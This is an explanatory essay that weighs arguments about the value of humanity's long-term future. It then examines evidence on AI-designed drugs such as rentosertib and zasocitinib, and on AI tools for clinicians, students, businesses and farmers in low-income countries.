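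Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to her and to the philosopher Johann Frick, pointing out that both assume possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to be brought into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that neither moral theory requires this assumption. But if possible people do have such claims, every couple who decides against another child rejects such a claim. Defenders of these claims would have to explain why parents may usually override them but humanity as a whole may not.

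Contractualism is also a theory of what people owe one another, not a complete account of which outcomes are better. Someone could agree with Finneron-Burns that voluntary extinction wrongs nobody and still think the end of civilisation would be a very great loss.

### Whether humanity would last long in any case

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count in full. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that people who stress the danger of extinction usually think the risk is high, and that a lasting high risk makes the expected future short. His simplest model gives the future a value of

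v × (1 − r) / r

where v is the value of one century and r is the risk of extinction in each century. If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth 4 centuries, and if r is 1 per cent, it is worth 99. Now suppose that people could remove all the risk from the present century but none from later ones. The total would rise from 4 to 5 in the dangerous world and from 99 to 100 in the safer one. Either way, they gain just one century.

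Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent would then be worth five years of human existence. Bostrom's figure of over 10 million years assumes that a civilisation that settles the stars can expect to last billions of years.

Reducing the risk is much more valuable if the danger is temporary, a possibility called the "time of perils" after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table shows Thorstad's results, in centuries of human existence, for an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent.

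| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The action is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. These figures are based on every century having the same value, and they would be higher if later centuries had more or happier people.

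Thorstad doubts the risk will fall far enough. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds too little detail in their accounts to explain such a large drop. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies should spend more on safety, since extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad replies that new technology, not consumption, causes most of the danger. Countries also tend to spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

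Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting one body in charge of managing the risks. Bostrom suggests that risk might fall once humanity reaches technological maturity, because settlements on many planets would be hard to destroy all at once, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee threats. If Bostrom is right, surviving the arrival of advanced AI could lead to a very long future, and the case for reducing its risks would be much stronger than Thorstad's simplest model implies. But a single body powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe might also be able to make bad government permanent.

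### Whether the future would be good

The future that extinction would take away is a loss only if it would have been good. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, meaning one that is easy to accept. Most people think that present lives are usually worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. But whoever is in charge might not provide them, and a very large future could contain suffering on an equally large scale.

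The amount of suffering that would make the future worse than no future depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. At a weight of 10, a future with 9 units of happiness for every unit of suffering would be worse than no future. He expects missed chances to create good to be more common than the creation of suffering, but he is far from certain.

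Ord replies that survival would be worth protecting even if the future looked more likely to be bad than good, because later generations will know more about whether the future is worth having, and extinction would leave nobody to use that knowledge. This is a good reason not to give up on the future too early, but it depends on later generations being free to change course. If a permanent dictatorship inflicted great suffering, its subjects could learn that the future was bad but be unable to change it.

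MacAskill's nearer goal is "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a very good future without having to know in advance what that future looks like. In a viatopia, the risk of existential catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, people would make major decisions after careful thought, and many possible futures would still be open. A world in which a few owners of AI made every important decision would not be a viatopia, even if it had ended extreme poverty.

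## Can AI shorten the path from discovery to treatment?

Better medicine is one benefit of AI that people can already start to check, because companies have been testing AI-designed drugs on patients for several years. Amodei expects advanced AI to bring 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years. The drugs now in trials came from much weaker systems than the one he has in mind, so their results can't refute his prediction, but they do show which parts of drug development AI does and doesn't speed up.

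### The stages of drug development

Drug development usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (often a protein) that plays a part in a disease. Researchers look for a compound that changes how the target behaves, improve it over many rounds, and choose the best version as their candidate. They test the candidate in animals and then in three phases of human trials. If it passes, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve it.

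The table's trial sizes, times and pass rates are FDA figures, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The last column is a simplified timeline for the example that follows.

| Stage | What researchers want to know | Usual time | Share that moves on | Years in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | What might treat the disease? | 2.5 to 5 years | | 3 |
| Animal tests | Is it safe enough to try in people? | Varies | | 1 |
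| Phase 1, 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 70 per cent | 1 |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 33 per cent | 2 |
| Phase 3, 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30 per cent | 4 |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Varies | | 1 |

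Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, gives an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years to find a drug candidate in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, while the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5 years. CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery* cites PhRMA, the drug industry's lobby group, as saying the whole process takes 10 to 15 years.

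Multiplying the three pass rates suggests that about 6 per cent of drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. CNA reports that nearly nine in ten fail, which would leave slightly more than 10 per cent. Most failures come in phases 2 and 3, after years of work, when companies find out whether the drug helps patients.

### How many years faster discovery would save

The example project takes 12 years. If AI made the search for a target and a molecule ten times faster, that stage would shrink from 3 years to about four months. The whole project would then take 9.3 years, making it only 1.3 times as fast. Even an instant search would save at most 3 years. If the search and the animal tests both became ten times faster, the project would take 8.4 years.

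Saving 2.7 years is far less than compressing a century of progress into a decade, but it is still worthwhile. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), for example, scars the lungs until patients can't breathe, and untreated patients typically survive for two to three years. A drug that arrived 2.7 years sooner would reach many people who would otherwise have died waiting for it.

Companies report that AI has sped up drug discovery, though not tenfold so far. Insilico says it now takes 13 months on average to reach a drug candidate, two to four times as fast as the industry average it quotes. Large drug companies told CNA about similar gains. Novartis has cut its average time from three years to between 18 and 24 months. Novo Nordisk has cut one part of discovery from about 64 weeks to 12. It used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, each lasting eight weeks,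 and now needs three rounds of four weeks. All these figures come from the companies themselves, and Insilico also sells its software.

Slow laboratory work may keep discovery from speeding up much further. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty argues that the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Researchers can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium, so they have to try it. McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse and whose laboratory took six months to find that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling an experiment. A more capable AI system might have suspected the gasket sooner, but someone would still have had to test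 for the problem.

McCarty thinks researchers could relieve some of these limits. They could use a marine bacterium that doubles in 9.4 minutes, compared with 20 for the usual laboratory species, and cheaper DNA would let more people test more ideas. He also hopes for a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments. To build one, researchers would first need to run experiments that measure real cells far better.

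### Why the success rate matters more

Faster discovery brings each drug forward by a few years, while a higher success rate produces more drugs from each year of work. For example, companies might start enough projects each year to put 100 drugs into trials and win approval for 10 of them. If each drug took 12 years to develop, projects started from now on would deliver 180 drugs within 30 years.

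| Change | First approvals | Approved drugs within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 12 | 180 |
| Discovery ten times faster | Year 9.3 | 207 |
| Success rate rises from 10 to 11.5 per cent | Year 12 | 207 |
| Success rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent | Year 12 | 360 |

Raising the success rate by 1.5 percentage points would therefore produce as many extra drugs over 30 years as making discovery ten times faster. Faster discovery could also let companies start more projects. If they put twice as many drugs into trials and the failure rate stayed the same, they would also get 360 approvals. But they would need twice as many patients and far more money, and twice as many people would take drugs that don't work.

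To raise the success rate, AI would have to help researchers choose better targets. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, note that choosing the wrong target often leads to failure in phase 2, years later and at great cost. They work for or with Insilico, and the drug they describe, now called rentosertib, is the best test so far of whether AI can choose a target well.

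### Rentosertib: an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule

Insilico used a system called PandaOmics to look for a new drug target for fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. The researchers gave it data on gene activity in tissue from IPF patients, maps of how genes and proteins interact, and the text of research papers, grant applications and trial records. Several algorithms each ranked genes by how promising they looked. The researchers then narrowed the search to kinases, a family of proteins that switch other proteins on and off, and filtered for ones that were new to the disease and that a small molecule could reach. TNIK, a kinase already known from cancer research, ranked first on a final list of five.

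Insilico had tested this method by training it on data from before a certain date and having it predict which targets would attract drug companies afterwards. The test is sensible, but it measures how well the system anticipates the industry's interest, and most targets that interest the industry fail. TNIK was also only partly novel. Nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF, but earlier research had connected it with several of the pathways that drive fibrosis.

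A second system, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. Other researchers had already worked out the shape of TNIK, so Insilico's chemists could choose the pocket where the protein normally binds its fuel and tell the system where in it a drug should attach. They then made and tested the most promising designs. The first molecules bound strongly to TNIK, but they barely dissolved and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. Further rounds produced rentosertib. The work took about 18 months from the search for a target to the choice of a candidate. People played a large part throughout, from setting the filters to running the experiments.

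After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. It enrolled 71 people with IPF at 22 sites in China. For 12 weeks, patients received either rentosertib or a placebo, assigned at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

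| Group | Patients | Patients with serious adverse events | Average change in lung capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 3 | −20.3 mL |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 2 | |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 4 | |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 7 | +98.4 mL |

The gain at the top dose is encouraging because existing drugs for IPF slow the loss of lung capacity but don't restore it. The gain is also larger than 80 mL, which is roughly what *TechBio 3.0* treats as the smallest change that matters to patients. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, so chance could have strongly affected the results. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. A rough calculation from these ranges puts the drug's advantage over the placebo between slightly below zero and about 245 mL. The trial also tested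 three dosing schedules, which made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance.

Lung capacity is also hard to measure consistently. Two patients' readings changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, six times the average gain at the top dose. Neither patient was in the top-dose group, and Insilico ran a separate analysis that excluded both.

Safety is a bigger worry than Insilico's account suggests. The company describes the rate of serious adverse events as low, but by the counts in the table, from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, 39 per cent of patients on the top dose had one, compared with 18 per cent on placebo. These events include anything serious that happened during treatment, whatever the cause, and a difference of four patients could be chance. The adverse events that most often made patients stop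 treatment were liver damage and diarrhoea. Patients' reports on their quality of life were largely inconclusive, although patients on the top dose reported some improvement in coughing.

A phase 3 trial should answer most of these questions. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), the first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, and Insilico plans to enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. If half of them take the drug and their readings vary as much as those in phase 2a, the trial could measure the drug's advantage to within about 40 mL. An effect of 119 mL, the difference between the two averages in phase 2a, would then be clear. The trial won't show how well the drug works in other populations, though Insilico has been running a separate phase 2a trial in the United States. The phase 3 trial's main results are expected in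 October 2029, according to the trial registry.

### Zasocitinib and the dispute over what counts as AI

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns it, tested it in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants. The table shows the percentage of patients who reached each result after 16 weeks, with the first trial's figure listed before the second's. Apremilast is an older psoriasis pill.

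| Result | Zasocitinib | Placebo | Apremilast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 71 and 69 | 11 and 13 | 32 and 30 |
| Completely clear skin | 33 and 25 | 0.7 and 1 | 3 and 4 |

These results are strong, and the most common side effects were mild, such as colds and acne. Takeda then compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu, a newer rival that works on the same target. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu.

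Whether zasocitinib is a success for AI depends on what "AI" means. BioSpace's headline calls the compound "AI-designed", and Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* describes its design in similar terms. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulation. The simulation calculates from the forces between atoms how a small change to a molecule would affect how tightly it binds to its target. This doesn't have to involve learning from data, which is what most people now mean by AI. The head of research at Nimbus, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was not a term he would use for a compound identified in 2020.

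AI didn't choose the target either. Nimbus began work on the protein, TYK2, around 2016, and Bristol Myers Squibb proved the target's value with Sotyktu, which the FDA approved in 2022. Zasocitinib is a better molecule for a target already known to work. According to the Dermatology Times interview, modelling suggests that it blocks about 91 per cent of TYK2's activity over a day at the dose patients take, while Sotyktu blocks about 24 per cent. The difference matters to people with psoriasis, but many diseases have no proven target for a better molecule.

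The FDA accepted Takeda's application for zasocitinib in September 2026 and gave it priority review, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. The European Medicines Agency is also reviewing the drug. Takeda states that no regulator has approved zasocitinib for any use, and IntuitionLabs found that as of October 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many headlines will call it the first such drug, which will be true only under a broad definition of AI discovery or design.

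### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

One drug can succeed or fail by luck, so the success rate across all AI-discovered drugs is better evidence. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* by Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) is the best-known count. According to IntuitionLabs, it found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65 per cent. In phase 2, about 40 per cent passed, which is a typical rate.

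This pattern fits what AI has mostly done so far. Phase 1 tests whether people can tolerate a molecule, and designers can improve its chances by making sure that the body absorbs it well and that it doesn't stick to the wrong proteins. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so even a well-designed molecule fails if the target is wrong. The industry chemist Derek Lowe argues that choosing targets and predicting harm to people remain largely unsolved. The phase 1 figures give some reason to doubt him about harm, but the phase 2 figures support him about targets.

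A newer estimate is more favourable. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45 per cent of drugs from biotech companies built around AI advance from phase 2, compared with 29 per cent across the industry. If that difference held and nothing else changed, these companies would get 55 per cent more drugs to phase 3 from the same number of phase 2 trials. In the 30-year example, a 55 per cent rise in the overall success rate would yield about 100 extra drugs, nearly four times as many as faster discovery would.

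But PYMNTS notes that the clinical data are limited. If the 45 per cent came from only 20 drugs, for instance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 66 per cent, a range that includes the industry average. AI companies might also pick easier diseases, or move a drug on to phase 3 after weaker results because investors want to see progress. Approvals will be a better measure than advancement to the next phase, which companies decide for themselves.

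Too few drugs are in trials to settle the question yet. Jayatunga and colleagues counted 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in development, and only 24 drugs with targets that AI had found. CNA reported that another group of researchers had identified 129 AI-enabled candidates at 69 companies by March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier. The two counts may use different definitions. Most of the 129 are at an early stage, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that some earlier candidates have failed. Apart from rentosertib, the next important results should come from an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it optimised with AI. The antibody is in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

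Investment has grown much faster than the number of drugs in trials. Isomorphic Labs, for example, builds on AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Isomorphic has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a clinical trial or naming a drug it is working on, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it more quickly, but it doesn't show whether blocking that protein will make a patient better.

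### Are trials slow because most drugs barely work?

Amodei hopes a good drug could get through trials in about a year, because he thinks weak drugs are the main reason trials take so long. Statistics support part of this view, because a trial needs fewer patients when the drug is more effective. Suppose 11 per cent of patients get better on a placebo and 16 per cent on a new drug. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard of proof, a trial needs more than 700 patients in each group. If 71 per cent get better on the drug, as in the first zasocitinib trial, about a dozen in each group are enough.

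Yet Takeda's application rests on data from nearly 3,000 patients. Zasocitinib works so well that smaller trials could have shown its benefit. The most obvious reason to test so many people is safety. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 1,000, a trial has to give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. With a dozen patients, the chance would be about 1 per cent. A more effective drug doesn't reduce the number of people needed to find rare harms, although doctors and regulators may accept more uncertainty about harm when a disease is deadly and the benefit is large.

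The time that trials take is also hard to compress. Takeda followed patients for 52 weeks to see whether their skin stayed clear, because people may take the pill for years. That follow-up alone takes the full year that Amodei allows for the whole process. Zasocitinib will have taken about seven years, from the identification of the compound in 2020 to a decision in early 2027. The COVID vaccines that Amodei cites could be tested faster because so many people were catching the virus that a difference between the groups appeared within months. Trials of prevention can't produce results that quickly for a disease that develops over decades, such as Alzheimer's.

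Rentosertib's schedule shows another cause of delay, the time spent outside treatment. The first patients joined the phase 2a trial in June 2023, and the main phase 3 results should arrive in October 2029, more than six years later. Treatment lasts 12 weeks per patient in phase 2a and 52 weeks in phase 3, or about 15 months combined. The other four-fifths of the time goes on recruiting patients, analysing results and preparing for the next step. More than two years passed between the last patient finishing phase 2a and the first dose in phase 3.

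If each trial recruited its patients within three months, and phase 3 began three months after phase 2a ended, the same two courses of treatment would fit into about two years. Nothing biological prevents this, although Insilico may have needed some of the time to raise money, make enough of the drug or agree a plan with regulators. Amodei's explanation therefore seems incomplete, but his conclusion that trials could be much shorter is partly right. The delays that look easiest to remove are organisational, which he would class as human constraints.

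AI can help with some of them. Drug companies already use it to prepare documents for regulators. Sanofi told CNA that using AI on one asthma drug allowed it to skip a dose-selection study, which saved at least a year. That is more than a third of what tenfold faster discovery would save in the 12-year example, and the saving came from the clinical stage. But Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped compile the count of 129 candidates, doubts that AI drugs will win approval any sooner, because of bottlenecks in human trials and at regulators.

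Better evidence from early trials could also let companies abandon bad drugs sooner. In the simplified timeline, a drug that fails at the end of phase 3 has gone through seven years of human testing, compared with one year for a drug that fails at the end of phase 1. If AI could predict late failures early, companies could use the money and enroll the patients in trials of more promising drugs, and the overall success rate would rise even if no trial became shorter.

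### Slowing ageing

Bostrom hopes for therapies that reverse ageing, and Amodei for a lifespan of about 150 years. Both hopes go well beyond treating one disease at a time. Insilico sees rentosertib as a possible step in that direction. Doctors diagnose IPF over 60 times more often in people aged 75 and above than in those aged 18 to 34, and TNIK repeatedly appears in "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's age from gene activity or chemical marks on DNA. Other studies have linked TNIK to obesity, Alzheimer's disease and chronic inflammation.

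This is a reason to do more research, but weak evidence that blocking TNIK would slow ageing. A gene's activity may change as a result of ageing without causing any of the damage, just as hair turns grey. The phase 2a trial found changes in blood proteins related to scarring and inflammation, but a treatment for fibrosis should produce those changes whether or not it affects ageing more generally. Even if rentosertib cured IPF, patients with the disease, most of whom are over 60, would still face the other diseases of old age.

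A convincing trial of an anti-ageing drug would be large and slow. Suppose 10 per cent of the older people in a trial would normally die within five years, and the drug cut that to 8 per cent. To detect the difference, researchers would need to follow more than 3,000 people in each group for the full five years. Even then, they would have shown only that the drug delays some deaths among people who are already old, which is far short of doubling the human lifespan.

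Researchers could get faster answers by measuring whether a drug slows an ageing clock. If a few months of treatment were enough to show an effect on the clock, they could test many drugs in the time one survival trial takes. AI would help most then, since it can propose far more candidates than anyone could follow for five years each. But researchers would first have to show that people whose clocks slow down live longer, which requires at least one of the long trials the clock is supposed to replace.

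## Do AI tools help people in poor countries?

Poor countries could gain from AI in medicine without waiting for new drugs. In low- and middle-income countries, 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached a health service, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Some of those people might have lived if the health worker who saw them had known or noticed more. Schools, farms and small businesses are short of expertise too, and AI can reach many of them through phones and computers people already own.

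### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They study for three years, do a one-year internship, and often have no doctor to consult. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check their work. Whenever an officer finishes part of a patient's electronic record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o with a summary of clinical guidelines. A green light means the model found no problem, and a yellow one comes with advice that the officer can ignore. A red one opens a warning that the officer has to read before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

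*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent physicians looked for errors in the clinicians' notes. The last two columns of the table are rough error rates calculated from the first two.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI |
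|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32 per cent | 11.3 | 28 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Choosing tests | 10 per cent | 27.8 | 36 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Diagnosis | 16 per cent | 18.1 | 35 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Treatment | 13 per cent | 13.9 | 55 per cent | 48 per cent |

These are useful gains for a tool that only comments on notes, but nearly half of visits still had a treatment error. All but one of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down, so a clinician who wrote fuller notes could appear to make fewer mistakes without treating patients any differently. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

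Agweyu and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and symptoms that don't clear up. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group, but after adjusting for clinic and officer, they found that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial didn't establish any benefit.

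The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted figure, a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures. The raw count of failures was slightly higher with the tool, at 102 compared with 94.

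The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and chief AI officer at PATH, the health nonprofit that sponsored the study, told Michigan Public that detecting one would take about 139,000 people, 14 times as many as the trial had. The trial's best estimate is that the tool prevents about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The model costs 4 cents per patient, not counting computers and staff, so if the estimate is right, each failure prevented costs $8. Even if the true effect were a tenth as large, it would cost only $80.

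### Why better notes didn't clearly make patients healthier

An expert panel again preferred the notes of officers who had the tool. The odds that the diagnosis was appropriate were 74 per cent higher in the AI group, and the results for treatment plans were similar. But 60 per cent of patients had fevers or infections, many of which clear up whatever the officer does. The 14-day follow-up was also too short to see most of the benefit of finding a chronic disease. It could easily miss the benefit in a case like one that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described to Michigan Public. She would have diagnosed a baby with a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

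Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified in 72 per cent of cases.

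A correct warning helps only if someone can act on it. In both groups, fewer than 6 per cent of the patients whom officers classed as at risk of diabetes were tested for it. Fewer than a quarter of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment. The trial doesn't show why, but a better language model won't help much if patients don't get the test or the medicine.

Penda was also unusually well prepared. It had used electronic records since 2017, and by 2020 it had simple automatic reminders that didn't use a language model. Together with other improvements, these raised adherence to national guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version of AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. While redesigning it, Penda found that advice often came too late if the tool waited until the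 patient left for the pharmacy, because the clinician had already explained the treatment. A clinic that keeps its records on paper would have to make many changes before it could expect even Penda's results. The researchers who ran the trial still want larger studies and tests outside Kenya, according to ReachMD.

AI may do more good by letting clinics see more people. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who had no part in the trial, told Michigan Public that this possibility excites him most. According to the World Bank, an AI system that reads eye images let clinics in Bangladesh screen nearly 40 per cent more diabetes patients a day for a complication that can cause blindness. The Bank also describes a similar tool that rejected over 20 per cent of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

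### Tutoring by chatbot

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of chatbot tutoring in Edo State in southern Nigeria. Students in their first year of senior secondary school, aged about 15, used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, to practise English after school for six weeks. A teacher coordinated the sessions. The trial took place in nine public schools, according to VoxDev, and included 800 students, according to Vota (2025) in *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria*.

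The programme raised test scores by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. If the 800 students were split evenly and all took the test, the margin of error would be about 0.14 either way, so the effect is probably real. But the trial can't show how much of it was better English, because the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, according to a conference summary of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. Students could have improved on those parts just by using a chatbot for six weeks, even if their English stayed the same.

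The programme also gave students extra study time with a teacher in the room, which could raise scores without any AI. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need a comparison group with the same hours and teachers but no chatbot. The teacher may be important either way, since students can also use a chatbot to avoid thinking.

A cheaper, longer programme in Ghana used Rori, an AI maths tutor that works by text message. The World Bank reports that two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, roughly 35 hours of tutoring, produced nearly a full year of learning. The programme cost about $5 per student, or about $200 for a class of 40, which is about the average size in primary schools in low-income countries.

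How much a "year of learning" is worth depends on how much students normally learn in a year. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 89 per cent of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, so an ordinary school year may be a low standard. A year of learning would still be a very good return on $5. Rori also has a better chance of spreading than a tutor that needs computers and a fast connection, because it runs on basic phones and weak networks. In 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in the region lacked regular electricity and 68 per cent lacked consistent internet access.

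Other programmes help teachers rather than students. In Sierra Leone, teachers increasingly used an AI assistant on WhatsApp instead of web search, because its advice on matching lessons to their students' level was cheaper and more useful. This shows that teachers value the tool, but it doesn't show that their students learn more.

### Business advice that helped the strongest

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI assistant on WhatsApp that advised them on stock, customers and marketing. On average, it didn't improve their results. Businesses that were already doing well gained from the advice, while weaker ones did worse. The World Bank attributes the difference to the more successful owners being better at choosing and applying advice.

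The same suggestion can help one business and harm another. Suppose a chatbot tells two cafés, each selling 100 meals a day, to cut the price of a meal from $2.00 to $1.80 to attract customers. At the first café, a meal costs $1.00 to make, so profit per meal falls from $1.00 to 80 cents, and the owner needs to sell 125 meals a day to earn as much as before. At the second, a meal costs $1.60 to make, so profit per meal falls from 40 to 20 cents, and the owner needs to sell 200. An owner who knows the café's costs can reject the idea, but one who doesn't may follow it and lose money.

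AI Consult's users have less to work out, because the tool examines a patient's record and points to a specific problem. A business owner has to decide what to ask, describe the business accurately and choose among several plausible answers. This difference may also explain why AI has helped less experienced workers in jobs such as customer support, where the task is narrower and the right answer is often easier to recognise.

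The Kenyan result fits evidence from China, where the World Bank finds that firms gained most from AI if they were already highly productive and operated in places with good digital infrastructure, finance and competitive markets. Judging a tool by its average effect can therefore be misleading. If half of all owners gained 10 per cent and the other half lost 10 per cent, the average change would be zero, but the first half would gain more than a fifth relative to the second.

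Many firms have started using AI without waiting for better evidence. In the Bank's surveys of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about one in five small firms used AI chatbots, compared with one in four in the United States. But the surveys covered only formal firms with at least five workers. More than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, so the surveys leave out many of the people who most need to earn more.

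### Weather forecasts for farmers

According to the World Bank, AI monsoon forecasts helped farmers in the Indian state of Telangana decide how much to plant and spend before they knew how good the rains would be. Some increased their spending on the farm by as much as a third, while others made net savings of up to $560. Farmers there had relied little on information from the government, so the forecasts gave them new information.

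The higher spending shows that farmers trusted the forecast enough to act on it, but it benefits them only if the forecast is right. The $560 is the top of a range, so the average farmer would have saved less.

The value of a forecast depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose planting costs $200, the harvest sells for $500 in a good year and $100 in a bad one, and half of all years are good. A farmer who always plants makes $300 in good years and loses $100 in bad ones, for an average profit of $100 a year. With a perfect forecast, the farmer would plant only in good years and average $150. If the forecast were right 80 per cent of the time, the average would be $110. The less accurate forecast is therefore worth only $10 a year to this farmer, compared with $50 for a perfect one.

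Better AI models could therefore help farmers a great deal even if they improved forecast accuracy by only a few percentage points. Forecasts are also cheap to share, since one forecast can serve a whole district and go out by text message. India's government sent AI monsoon forecasts to millions of farmers in 2025, but that number doesn't show how many of them changed their plans or earned more.

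### Finding the poorest households

AI could also help governments get money to the people who need it most. Nearly ending extreme poverty in 23 countries would cost an estimated $170 billion a year, and most of that cost comes from not knowing exactly who is poor. Cutting this extra cost by a tenth would save nearly $14 billion a year.

One method predicts people's living standards from their mobile phone records instead of from features of their homes. An algorithm learns from a small survey which patterns of calls and payments correlate with poverty, then estimates the poverty of everyone else on the network without home visits. Togo used this method to help choose who received emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic, when door-to-door surveys were difficult.

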